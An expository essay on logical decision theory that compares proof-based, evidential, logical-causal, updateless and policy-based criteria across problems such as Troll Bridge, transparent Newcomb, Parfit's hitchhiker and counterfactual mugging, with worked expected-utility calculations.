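Troll Bridge is different because a better search doesn't remove the problem. PA proves that if A crosses, PA is inconsistent, and that if A stays off, PA is consistent. Suppose a computation uses a halting oracle to check whether PA contains a contradiction. A can prove that the check has one result if it crosses and another if it stays off, so by the material-implication criterion A controls the result. But the result is a fact of arithmetic, like the sum on the pocket calculator, so A doesn't control it. The criterion gave the right answer for the calculator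 only because A could prove the sum outright, and A can't prove that PA is consistent.

Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that A controls the consistency of PA. One commenter argues that anything could control it, since PA would be inconsistent if a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling. Demski replies that an agent using PA can rule out such a ball without proving PA consistent, because PA proves that no statement is both true and false. He thinks the crux of the dispute about Troll Bridge is whether A's belief that it has this control is reasonable.

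A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* noticed that the genuine implications in Newcomb's problem can be proved without knowing anything about A, and suggested using this to test whether an implication is genuine. The test would forbid A to use its own code, which would block both F and T because their proofs depend on how A makes decisions. But Slepnev points out that A has to find its own copies in the world program. They may not be clearly marked, and A may need its code to recognize them, as with Nesov's A2().

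We could therefore let A use its code only to prove that other computations are equivalent to its own. This admits the predictor, but it also readmits the check for a contradiction, because PA proves that the check finds one if and only if A crosses. The two equivalences are logically alike but differ in which side explains the other. A2() is a prediction because it tracks what A does, whereas A would cross only because its theory was inconsistent. Material implication doesn't capture this difference, because "A crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent" is equally true with its two sides swapped.

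## Is it enough that two outputs are logically correlated?

An agent that acts only on proofs can't use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, because that accuracy doesn't let the agent prove what the predictor forecast. Logical correlation requires only that a reasoner who has computed neither output would change her probabilities for one if she learned the other.

### Probabilities for unfinished computations

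Standard probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what she knows, so if she knows A's code and input, she must already be certain of A's output. But a real reasoner who has not worked out the billionth digit of pi can sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. She has *logical uncertainty* because she has all the information she needs but has not finished computing.

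Two unfinished computations can be related. If two machines are about to compute that digit by different methods, learning one result should make her almost certain of the other. This relation is logical correlation, and it can be partial. Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of outputting 1. Its imperfect copy agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever output A gives:

| | Copy outputs 1 | Copy outputs 2 | Total |
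|---|---|---|---|
| A outputs 1 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| A outputs 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The probability that the copy outputs 1 is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9 given that A outputs 1, and 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1 given that A outputs 2. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, where 1 means cooperating:

EU(cooperate) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

EU(defect) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The agent who cooperates follows the ordinary evidential formula but applies it to mathematical facts as well as physical ones. She has what we can call *evidential control*.

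The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* (functional decision theory) describes a case where this view seems plainly better than the causal one. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that does. Since the copies all act alike, pressing brings $997 and not pressing brings nothing. But a causal theorist reasons that the other two either both press or both refrain, and that in either case her own press costs $1 and gains nothing. In a variant, the only cost is a $1 penalty if exactly one copy presses. The penalty can never apply because the copies act alike, but a causal theorist who thinks the others might refrain still won't press, in order to avoid it.

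### Which of the five computations count

The table shows how likely each result is given each of A's outputs. For the calculator, s is the probability A gives to 7336 before doing the sum.

| Result | Given A() = 1 | Given A() = 2 | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy outputs 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed copy outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Predictor forecasts 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Forecaster forecasts 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes, if A hasn't seen his records |
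| Calculator displays 7336 | s | s | No |

The predictor is no longer a problem, because A doesn't have to prove that she is accurate or know how she works.

For the forecaster, suppose A starts out thinking it equally likely that 99% of agents like it chose 1 and that 99% chose 2, and knows that he forecasts whatever the majority did. If it learns that its own output is 1, the probability that he forecast 1 becomes

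(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

So if the forecaster decides whether to fill box B, A should take one box, just as it should with a predictor who had read its code. The other criteria are all stricter. The records may have been complete before anyone built A, and may contain nothing that would have been different if A had chosen differently. As in Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

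If A reads the records first, it knows the forecast, so its choice no longer shifts the probability and it should take both boxes. A therefore controls the forecast only if it hasn't read the records, which is an odd thing for control to depend on.

### Probabilities from a logical inductor

The criterion requires probabilities for mathematical statements. The best-known source is a *logical inductor*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. It represents each statement's probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor revises its prices each day so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Prices therefore reflect patterns long before proofs are available. If a sequence of digits shows no pattern that a fast program could exploit, the price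 of "the next digit is 7" settles near $0.10.

Researchers at MIRI have studied an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility given each of its possible outputs, and chooses the output with the highest estimate. Its main fault is that these estimates can be unreliable for outputs it almost never chooses. The inductor bases its estimates on prices in a market where traders bet, and a bet on what happens if the agent defects is called off if the agent cooperates. If the agent always cooperates, a trader with absurd views about defecting never loses money on them, so nothing pushes the prices towards sensible values.

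A small error can then have a large effect. Suppose A and its exact copy almost always cooperate, and the accurate probabilities are 0.999999 for "both cooperate" and 0.000001 for "both defect". The inductor wrongly moves 0.01 from "both cooperate" to "A defects and the copy cooperates". Each joint probability is off by at most 0.01, but the probability that the copy cooperates given that A defects rises from 0 to 0.01 / 0.010001, or about 0.9999. Defecting now seems to be worth about $1,000,900, so A defects. Here A will soon discover its mistake. If an error of the same size makes a good act look bad, A will avoid the act and may never discover the error.

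An obvious remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, so that bets about every act get settled. Suppose that A and its copy both normally cooperate, but each defects 1% of the time on the basis of its own random numbers. When A defects at random, its copy still cooperates 99% of the time. The evidence that A collects is therefore:

Average payoff when A defects = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

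Average payoff when A cooperates = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

This favours defecting. A random defection shows what the copy does when A's random numbers make it defect, but A needs to know what the copy does when A's reasoning leads it to defect. If A and the copy used the same random numbers, their moves would match again, so the advice A gets depends on how its programmer generates random numbers.

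### When the correlation runs the wrong way

Control should not be symmetrical in the way that correlation is. Suppose A is programmed to take one box if 6288 + 1048 is even and both boxes if it is odd, and has not done the sum yet. Given that A takes both boxes, the sum must be odd, so the probability that the calculator displays 7336 is 0. Given that A takes one box, the probability is higher. The criterion therefore implies that A controls the sum, although the sum determines what A does. The same thing happened in Troll Bridge, where A could prove that arithmetic was inconsistent if and only if it crossed.

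Yudkowsky and Soares say that evidential decision theorists go wrong by using conditional probabilities as if they were counterfactuals. The smoking lesion is the standard example, and logical uncertainty weakens the tickle defence, which relies on the agent's self-knowledge. Suppose an agent A knows all of its own code but has not yet worked out whether the code outputs "smoke". It knows that 99% of smokers and 1% of other people have the lesion, but it has no data on which codes go with the lesion. If it learns that its output is "smoke", it counts itself among the smokers and its probability of having the lesion rises to 0.99, even though it has learned only what its code outputs and nothing new about its physical makeup. So knowing all of its own code doesn't remove the correlation unless A can also tell from the code whether it has the lesion.

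*Operationalizing FDT* leaves open whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could ever face the smoking lesion problem, and whether evidential decision theory is definite enough to determine what she should do. The answer may depend on whether she knows her own algorithm and which part of it she identifies with.

In the post's own test case, *logical XOR blackmail*, the strength of the correlation is not ambiguous in this way. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both (this is the "XOR", or exclusive "or"). As far as you can tell, burning money does nothing to keep you alive. But you will certainly live given that you burn it, and certainly die soon given that you don't. If you value your life at more than $10, evidential decision theory recommends burning the money. So does the material-implication criterion, since you can prove a different outcome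 for each act.

Suppose that 1% of people who would burn the money and 1% of people who would refuse have a fatal disease, and that a person finds such a proof whenever it would be correct. Burners then find it only if they are healthy, because a sick burner would both die and burn the money. Refusers find it only if they are sick. Everyone who finds the proof therefore lives if they are a burner and dies if they are a refuser. But the death rate is 1% in both groups, so burners lose an average of 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 without reducing their risk of death.

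I take this to be a strong case against

 treating a bare correlation as control. It is not conclusive, because someone with firm evidential intuitions can simply accept that she should pay. One could also refuse for a different reason, namely that before finding the proof one would have wanted to commit to refusing.

Another reply is that nobody could be in this position. In the usual XOR blackmail, the agent learns the XOR statement from a trustworthy predictor's letter. Agents who follow the procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* can't learn it that way, because they never update their probabilities on observations. This rule is meant to stop them from counting their copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. Suppose she decides on waking that two wakings are twice as likely as one, and also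 counts the winnings from both. She will then bet at odds of 4 to 1, although the bet breaks even at 2 to 1. It is hard to see how anyone could deduce the XOR statement without observations unless burning the money and dying were logically connected.

### Adding a direction

According to the post, some logical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that A's algorithm takes one box causes the predictor to fill box B, and not the other way around. Similarly, in arithmetic, a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. The fact that 27 − 25 = 2 helps explain why there are two cases, but the number of cases doesn't explain why 27 − 25 = 2.

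The proposal defines this *logical causality* by conditional independence, as statisticians often do with ordinary causality. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives us no further information about the other. Every causal graph implies a pattern of such independences, so the pattern is evidence about the graph.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of outputting 1. The predictor always works out A's output correctly, but a random fault reverses her forecast 1% of the time. Whether there was a fault is independent of A's output. Once we know the forecast, the two become dependent, because if the forecast is 1 and there was a fault, A outputs 2. The standard conclusion from this pattern is that arrows lead from both the fault and A's output into the forecast, so A's output does not depend on the forecast.

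This doesn't yet show that the forecast depends on A's output, because something else might determine both, as the lesion determines both smoking and cancer. To find out, we add the suspected common cause to the graph. Smoking and cancer are independent given the lesion, so no arrow connects them. An agent who intervenes on her output in this graph will smoke. In logical XOR blackmail, she will keep her $10 if the graph has no arrow from burning money to dying. The author also takes seriously a variant that doesn't cut the arrows leading into the agent's output, in which she still pays.

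### Three sources for the graph

The agent needs a joint probability distribution over logical facts to find the independences. Any agent with limited computing power has to choose before it has finished every relevant computation, so its model of the world should already include such a distribution. But if the agent knows the facts in question, their probabilities are all 0 or 1, and there are no correlations to find. It therefore has to forget what it knows, perhaps by returning to an earlier state or erasing certain arguments from memory. The proposal doesn't include a specific method for this.

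A logical inductor makes the idea more precise because it has a sequence of earlier states. The agent can check how two known facts are related by looking at the probabilities the inductor assigned on a day when both were still uncertain.

The third source requires no forgetting. Write K(X) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a string X. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is the length we save by producing them together:

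I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

This idea can be applied to arguments. Roughly, two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that having one proof helps in writing the other. People often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, so the final version uses *heuristic arguments*, which support a claim without proving it.

One commenter asks how this measure could represent negative dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. With the reversed copy, an argument that A outputs 1 is most of an argument that the copy outputs 2, so the measure will correctly link the two outputs. But it doesn't specify what the copy would output if A output 2, so the agent also needs to know how the outputs vary together.

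### Does this escape the circle?

The definition isn't circular, because we can say which facts are independent given which others without mentioning control. It also replaces some of the judgement that functional decision theorists otherwise use to draw their graphs.

The procedure still starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent checks against the independences and revises. The author acknowledges that a proper formalization would do without the guess, and that several graphs can fit the same probabilities. With only two variables, for instance, an arrow in either direction between A's output and the forecast fits any probability table equally well. The author replies that real graphs have many variables, so if one fact doesn't cause another, some independence will probably reveal it, and also regards the independences as the only part of causality that matters. That last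 claim can't be right for an agent who intervenes, because A should take one box if the arrow leads from A's output to the forecast, and both if it leads the other way.

Adding variables to the graph doesn't help when one output is an exact copy of the other. If a reasoner is certain that two outputs are equal, whatever is independent of one is independent of the other, so the graph would fit equally well with the two swapped. The same is true of the check for contradictions in Troll Bridge.

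The agent could go back to a state in which it had not yet discovered the equivalence, but it would have to choose which one. In a very early state, it may treat A and its copy as unrelated, while in a late one it may be certain of both outputs. The author raises the same problem by asking how to forget the value of a logical fact without forgetting its causal relations to others. If we pick the state that gives the links we expected, we are again relying on a prior judgement about control.

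### Beliefs about acts that agents do not take

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to predict their own acts along with everything else. Each hypothesis, called a *universe*, specifies how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. When the agent considers an act, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. A causal agent would update only on what it observes. The team chose this evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. They set functional decision theory aside as hard to formalize in their setting.

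They measure *functional similarity* by how far the agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are correlated. If w is its prior probability for a hypothesis, the similarity in a universe with policy π and environment ν is

S = log [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

This is zero if the two are independent. It measures correlation but not the direction of any influence. Meulemans and colleagues note that the formula would pick up any coupling in the prior, including coupling unrelated to similar reasoning.

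One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two such agents, each of which cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each agent starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Suppose that both have defected so far, and let m be the probability that an independently drawn policy would have done so. The probability of a copy is now

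q = α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

With these payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting by 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates once q exceeds one half. If α is 0.2, it defects at first, when m is 1 and q is 0.2. It switches to cooperating if m falls below 0.25, and otherwise defects forever. The paper argues for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

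After the switch, both agents always cooperate, which raises the problem of rare acts again. The framework requires every act to have a positive probability, which the agent can ensure by including a universe where everything happens at random. The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but not necessarily sensible. If the agent would now defect only in the random universe, then defecting implies that it is in that universe, where the other player's move is a coin toss. Defecting is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as cooperating with a copy.

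In the limit, the agent may give its unchosen acts a probability of zero, which leaves it without beliefs about what would happen if it took them. Meulemans and colleagues supply these beliefs from a separate distribution over universes that respect the possible functional relations between the agents, such as kinship or shared code. An agent that considers an act it would never take infers that it is in one of these other universes, and uses the distribution to work out what the other agents would do there. For exact copies, the distribution can give a tiny probability to both defecting and zero to only one defecting. An agent that considers defecting then expects its copy to defect too, so mutual cooperation is stable.

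Some restriction of this kind is necessary. The team proves that when agents also have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be stable for some choice of beliefs about the acts that nobody takes. For instance, an agent that believes any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic will never try one, and so never discover its mistake. An agent can also cooperate for a mistaken reason. If it believes that its environment copies its move, it will think it causes its twin to cooperate and act just like an agent that treats its move as evidence.

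Using a distribution over functional relations avoids the need to suppose something impossible or guess a graph by intuition, but someone has to supply the distribution. If it contains only universes in which the twins share a policy, A should cooperate. If it instead holds the twin's policy fixed whatever A does, the same definitions yield the classical equilibrium, in which both defect.

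## Can a choice control a computation whose result has already been seen?

In Newcomb's problem, A chooses before it learns what the predictor forecast. By the criterion of logical correlation, A would lose control of the forecast if it looked inside box B first. Updateless decision theorists deny this and hold that A should make the choice it would have wanted to make before it looked.

### Three problems

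In Drescher's *transparent Newcomb problem*, A can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that A will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. A now sees two full boxes.

A policy for this problem covers what to do if box B is full and what to do if it is empty. If it is empty, A should obviously take the $1,000, so the policies worth comparing differ only in the response to a full box. With a 99% accurate predictor, their values are:

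Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

*Parfit's hitchhiker* is a man dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he promises to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. If he knows in advance what he will do in the city, his two policies are worth:

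Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker problem and the transparent Newcomb problem precisely equivalent, and adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the first does give the payoffs of the second. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay in the hitchhiker problem and take both boxes in the Newcomb problem. Even for the evidential theorist, once she is in the city or has seen the million, giving up $1,000 is only bad news. Functional decision theorists pay and take one box.

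Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains this, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But the betrayal may be more than framing, because the hitchhiker made a promise and A promised the predictor nothing. If the hitchhiker should pay because he owes the money, the intuition about the driver doesn't support leaving $1,000 in a box.

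Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* is harder to accept. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks A for $100. If it lands tails, she gives A $10,000, provided she predicts that A would have paid on heads. A starts with $100, and the predictor never errs:

Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The coin has landed heads. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose life has been saved by the time he pays, A knows it will get nothing for its $100.

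### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai's theory, which he set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends paying in all three problems if the predictions are good enough. Its agent is the program S, which turns an input X (its memories and observations) into an output Y. It works as follows:

1. The programmer gives S a list of world programs, any of which might describe the universe, and a utility function over the ways they might run.
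2. When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
3. A subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" estimates how the world programs would then run.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the mathematical intuition as a function M. For an input X, an output Y and a combination E of execution histories, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if S were to return Y on X. The value of an output is then

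EU(Y, on input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

S uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but not to rule out world programs or raise the probability of those that fit what it has seen. In the counterfactual mugging, S still averages over both results of the coin after receiving the input "heads". Its output for that input matters both when the predictor asks for the money and when, after tails, she works out what S would have done. She need not be very accurate, because paying $100 on heads is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a payment on tails by more than one percentage point.

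*Another attempt to explain UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes such an agent as being all its copies at once. The agent can still respond to evidence exactly as an ordinary Bayesian would, although this description can make it sound as if it ignores evidence. In Dai's example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it wants to maximize a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball was red. S receives "red" as its input only in the orders of drawing that begin with a red ball, so its output for "red" affects its score in exactly those orders. Four ninths of them have a red ball second, so S states 4/9, the same probability it would have reached by updating.

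Updating makes a difference only when S's output for X affects something in a run where S never receives X. Predictors create such effects because they can work out what S would do in situations that don't arise.

### What the mathematical intuition has to supply

Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequence and counts both. If a world program calls S on X, it receives Y, and whatever follows as the program runs is a *computational consequence* of the choice. The choice has *logical consequences* for programs that instead call a different subroutine, one that always returns the same output as S or just the first bit of that output. An exact copy and a reversed copy both call S, so their outputs are computational consequences. If a predictor proves theorems about S, then S controls the predictor through logical consequences. The calculator's sum is neither kind of consequence.

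The theory's criterion is that a choice controls whatever depends logically on S returning Y on X, but the theory doesn't define logical dependence. Dai described the treatment of logical uncertainty as an open problem and assumed that the mathematical intuition would somehow handle it. This gap remains in McAllister's definition of M, which refers to what "would" happen "if" S were to return Y, because the rival criteria interpret those words differently. One could specify M using proved implications, as Nesov did, or using conditional probabilities or interventions on a graph.

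One could fill it in with a causal theorist's belief that the forecast stays the same whatever S returns. S would then keep its $100 in the counterfactual mugging and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though it never updated on anything. Refusing to update is therefore separate from controlling a prediction, and an agent needs both to pay in the mugging.

Dai has defended his placeholder by pointing out that evidential decision theorists don't explain where their prior probabilities come from, and causal theorists don't explain their causal probabilities. This is a fair defence of the theory's form, but the theory still relies entirely on the placeholder to determine which computations a choice controls.

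### From acts to policies

In 2010 Dai found that his algorithm could fail because it chose one output at a time. Suppose someone copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its number and must choose option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Suppose S receives the input 1. To evaluate A and B, it needs to know how its output on 1 bears on its output on 2, and no simple answer helps:

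- If the other copy would choose the same option, both options pay nothing.
- If the other copy would choose the opposite option, both options pay $10. S may as well choose A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.
- If the other copy's choice is independent and equally likely to be A or B, both options are worth $5, and S is again indifferent.

Dai's repair, which he called UDT1.1, is to choose a whole policy before looking at the input. There are four policies here, and two of them give different options to the two numbers. S picks one of these two, for example "A on 1, B on 2", and then looks up what it prescribes for the number it has received. The other copy runs the same code, so it picks the same policy and chooses the other option. In McAllister's notation, M now depends on a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs instead of on X and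 Y:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The original algorithm would also succeed with a suitable mathematical intuition, for example one that leads S to expect the other copy to choose B when S receives 1 and A when S receives 2. But whoever gave S those expectations would already have solved the problem and written the answer into the agent.

S on input 1 and S on input 2 are two different computations. Dai took his example to show that considering the logical correlations between them isn't always enough to get a good result, even when every copy wants the same thing. *UDT1.01* gives a similar diagnosis, in which an agent that considers changing only its own move is like a player who acts independently, while an agent that chooses a policy teams up with its other selves. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of functional decision theory that chooses among policies, though they say this makes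 no difference to the problems in their paper.

### Four ways to suppose a choice

An agent can also pay the driver without discarding all its observations. *Operationalizing FDT* starts from an ambiguity in what it means to intervene. Intervening can mean cutting the arrows that lead into the choice and then setting its value, or it can also include forgetting whatever one has observed downstream of the choice before setting the value. In causal decision theory the two are equivalent, because everything downstream of an act is in the future and has not been observed yet.

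In a graph that includes logical facts, they differ. Whether the hitchhiker's algorithm pays influences whether the driver takes him to the city, so his being in the city is downstream of his choice, and he has already observed it. He also has the option of leaving the incoming arrows in place. That makes four ways of supposing a choice:

| | Keep all observations | Forget observations downstream of the choice |
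|---|---|---|
| **Cut the arrows into the choice** | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| **Leave the arrows into the choice** | Refuses to pay | Pays |

In the left column, he knows that he is safe whichever value he sets. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0, so he refuses unless he has made an earlier commitment. The lower left cell is ordinary evidential decision theory. In the right column, he no longer treats his rescue as certain, so paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$990,000.

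Cutting the arrows makes no difference for the hitchhiker, but in logical XOR blackmail it determines whether the agent keeps her $10 or burns it. The post's author is unsure whether to cut them. Leaving them in seems more likely to favour cooperating with distant strangers on the grounds that they probably reason as we do. Some evidential theorists welcome this.

According to the right column, a result that is downstream of the choice stays downstream after the agent has seen it, so the agent still controls it and should set the observation aside. To follow this instruction, the agent must already know which results are downstream of its choice, and it has to get that information from the graph.

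It also isn't enough for the counterfactual mugging. The coin is not downstream of A's choice, so A would still remember that it landed heads and would keep its $100. An agent following the procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* pays anyway, because the procedure forbids updating on observations. That rule doesn't cover what the agent learns by reasoning. The predictor could instead use a digit of pi, paying if the digit is odd and asking for money if it is even. If A has worked out that the digit is even, it refuses to pay unless it has also committed to disregarding some of its mathematical knowledge.

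### If the agent had seen different code

An agent may also have seen its own source code, from which it could in principle work out what it will do. Jessica Taylor has proposed a way for such an agent to consider its other options. Suppose a robot learns that its code is "A", does X, and later asks what would have happened if it had done Y. Taylor's answer is that the robot would have had different code, because one piece of code can't produce two policies. A robot whose policy was to do Y on seeing "A" would have been running something else, perhaps "B", and would therefore have seen "B" instead.

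On the *policy-dependent source code* view, what an agent sees depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after seeing it. To suppose that it acts differently, the agent must also suppose a different past, in which its programmers wrote different code. But every world that the agent considers is consistent. A proof that code A does X also can't mislead an agent considering Y, since that agent doesn't suppose that it is running A. Taylor therefore thinks that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

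The view applies to the transparent Newcomb problem. If the agent had been disposed to take both boxes on seeing them full, its code would have been different. A predictor who read that code would have left box B empty, and the agent wouldn't have seen the million.

Demski objects that the worlds in which an agent has different code may be very unlike its own. Suppose the agent has gone left many times and always received 10, while going right would give it 5. To consider going right, it must imagine having been programmed to go right despite this experience. The most likely worlds containing such a program might be odd ones where going right gives 100. The agent would then go right and get 5.

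He also describes a series of alternative selves, each with a built-in exception. The Nth goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. If a tenth of these selves live in worlds with very high rewards, one of the lucky ones will probably appear by about N = 10. That self would go right whenever the real agent has gone right less than 10% of the time, so going right looks to the agent like a way to be that self. The agent may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, even though left is always better. Demski admits he is guessing about how such an agent would reason.

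Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because it requires imagining a program that maximizes utility and yet prefers 5 to 10. She finds it more natural to imagine that the agent isn't a pure maximizer. She also compares the case to the smoking lesion and expects her view to have much in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

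Taylor's reply defends the supposition's coherence well, but Demski had objected to the advice it leads to. He found the view more plausible after their exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

### Paying when the loss is certain

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million in box B. First, causal and evidential agents would both commit to leaving it if they had advance notice, and what is rational to commit to should be rational to do without a commitment. Second, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, although information shouldn't make a rational agent worse off. Third, agents who leave the $1,000 usually find the million, while agents who would take it usually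 don't. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two arguments are persuasive because of the third.

Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that one should commit in advance and should also take the money if one hasn't done so. They see nothing irrational in this change of plan. Schwarz notes that decision theorists have long recognized that it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's, and he would rather pay her to keep quiet than have it come out. If she knew that he would expose her blackmail at any cost to himself, she wouldn't try it. Donald would therefore be better off with that disposition, but it doesn't follow that he should act on it once she has made her demand.

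The argument from utility shows which policy is better to have. It is less clear that the argument helps an agent who can already see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that 99 out of 100 agents who would take both boxes find box B empty, but an agent who sees a full box isn't one of those 99.

They have a better reply if the predictor never errs, as in Leong's version of the problem. An agent who would take both boxes then never sees them both full, so an agent who leaves the $1,000 gives up nothing that any agent could have had.

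This reply can't be used in the counterfactual mugging, because agents who refuse do find themselves asked for $100, and they keep it. A's output on "heads" still controls what the predictor would forecast after tails, in the sense that both are outputs of one function. But the predictor makes that forecast only in a world that A knows isn't its own. A person could accept a very broad criterion of control and still refuse to pay, because she sees no reason to spend $100 for someone who doesn't exist.

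*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these payments as something like cooperation with one's past self, and keeping them out of decision theory. According to the post, this gives the same recommendations but makes them much less counterintuitive. On this view, a critic can agree that paying has the higher expected utility from the earlier standpoint and still ask why the earlier self has any authority over the present one.

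### Which standpoint?

If the agent should act as it would have wanted to before its observations, we need to know how long before. In the counterfactual mugging, let q be the probability of heads from the chosen standpoint. Paying is better when

(1 − q) × $10,000 > q × $100,

which means when q is below about 0.990. Before the toss, q is 0.5 and A should pay. After it has seen the coin, q is 1 and A should refuse. Nothing in the formula says which moment to use.

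For physical coins, Dai's answer is to use the probabilities that the programmer built in. But a commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* points out an awkward consequence of deferring to a programmer. Suppose two people each design an AI, and the two AIs play a prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would themselves defect, each will want their AI to defect too. An AI that does what its creator would have wanted pays in the counterfactual mugging but defects against the other AI, however similar the two are.

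The difficulty is worse for mathematical facts. If the mugging depends on a digit of pi, an agent that wants to pay has to decide as it would have when it was still uncertain about the digit. But an agent that disregards what it has learned by reasoning also loses its reason to think that a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's code. Demski makes this point against versions of Taylor's view that are updateless about logic. Connecting source code with behaviour takes reasoning, and there is no reason to expect the beliefs an agent held before doing any to be accurate.

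The choice of standpoint also matters to causal theorists. A footnote in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who bases her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. If the agent evaluates policies causally from any standpoint after the agent's own birth, the best policy is still to take both boxes.

### Causal theories that evaluate policies

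A causal theorist who wants to take one box can move the choice to an earlier point in the causal graph. *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, by Barnett, defends *policy-based causal decision theory*. Barnett thinks causal decision theorists have the right notion of dependence but go wrong about predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act in a given situation. The theory therefore has a node for the agent's policy. It also requires that the agent not condition on observations from her lifetime. Barnett considers this essential for taking predictors into account, and a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

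Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham have developed related theories. All of these theories need an account of what a policy is and when the agent acquires it. If a policy is a physical state that existed before the prediction, its effects on the predictor are ordinary causal effects. But then setting the policy is like setting the "innards" in Salamon's list, and the agent still defects against an independently built twin.

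Cooper and colleagues ask instead whether an agent who chooses single acts by their causal effects could still arrive at the best policy. They generalize Neal's argument that a causal theorist should take one box because she may be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent, and on heads she decides at random whether to put the prize in box B, so her predictions are 75% accurate. If the prize is V, the policy of taking one box is worth 0.75V and the policy of taking both is worth 0.25V + $1,000, so taking one box is better when V exceeds $2,000.

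Whether a causal agent agrees depends on how she divides her probability among the places where she might be:

- If she gives each possible copy of herself equal weight, she has a one-third chance of being the simulation. Taking one box gains V in that case and costs $1,000 otherwise. It is better if V/3 > (2/3) × $1,000, so again if V exceeds $2,000.
- If she first gives heads and tails a half each, and then divides the half for tails between two copies, she has a one-quarter chance of being the simulation. One box is now better only if V exceeds $3,000.

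With a prize of $2,500, the second agent takes both boxes, although the other policy is worth $250 more. So the causal theorist needs the first way of counting, which philosophers call *thirding*.

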